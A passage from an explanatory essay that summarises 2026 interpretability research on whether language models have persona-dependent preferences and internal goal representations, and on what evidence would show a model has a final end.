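If a model can take on different personas, it isn't clear whose preferences the experiments measured. Marks and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Story Imprinting*, propose that the first stage of training teaches a model to simulate many characters and the second selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, the preference for writing metaphors over sorting words belongs to the assistant, and the same model could produce a character that loves sorting words.

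In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked inside two models for the source of their preferences. They found a pattern of activity that predicted which tasks the usual assistant would choose. The same pattern predicted the choices of very different personas, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. In one of the models, changing the pattern changed the choices. Different personas therefore seem to share some of the mechanism for ranking options.

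Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) asked in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* whether a model has internal states that work like goals. They gave a model multi-step programming tasks and found a small set of components that represented the next step before the model began to write it. When they copied this representation into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same step using different code. The representation remained active while the model wrote.

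But the model worked out each step by rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it had already written, rather than storing its goal as a person might. When the researchers made the relevant components read instructions for another task partway through, the model switched to the next step of that task about 94 per cent of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues say that whether this counts as having a goal depends on whether a goal must be a single persistent state or can be something an agent recovers each time it needs it.

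In either case, these goals came from the prompt. They resemble the aunt's aim of winning at cards, and they aren't evidence of whether the model has anything like her wish to please her nephew. To find a final end in a model, researchers would need to identify a goal that stays the same when both the instructions and the persona change. They would also need evidence that the model doesn't pursue it only as a means. Moving the coin provided such evidence for a small agent in a simple game, because the researchers knew which two things had always gone together in its training. But many things go together in the text a language model learns from, and nobody has a list of them.
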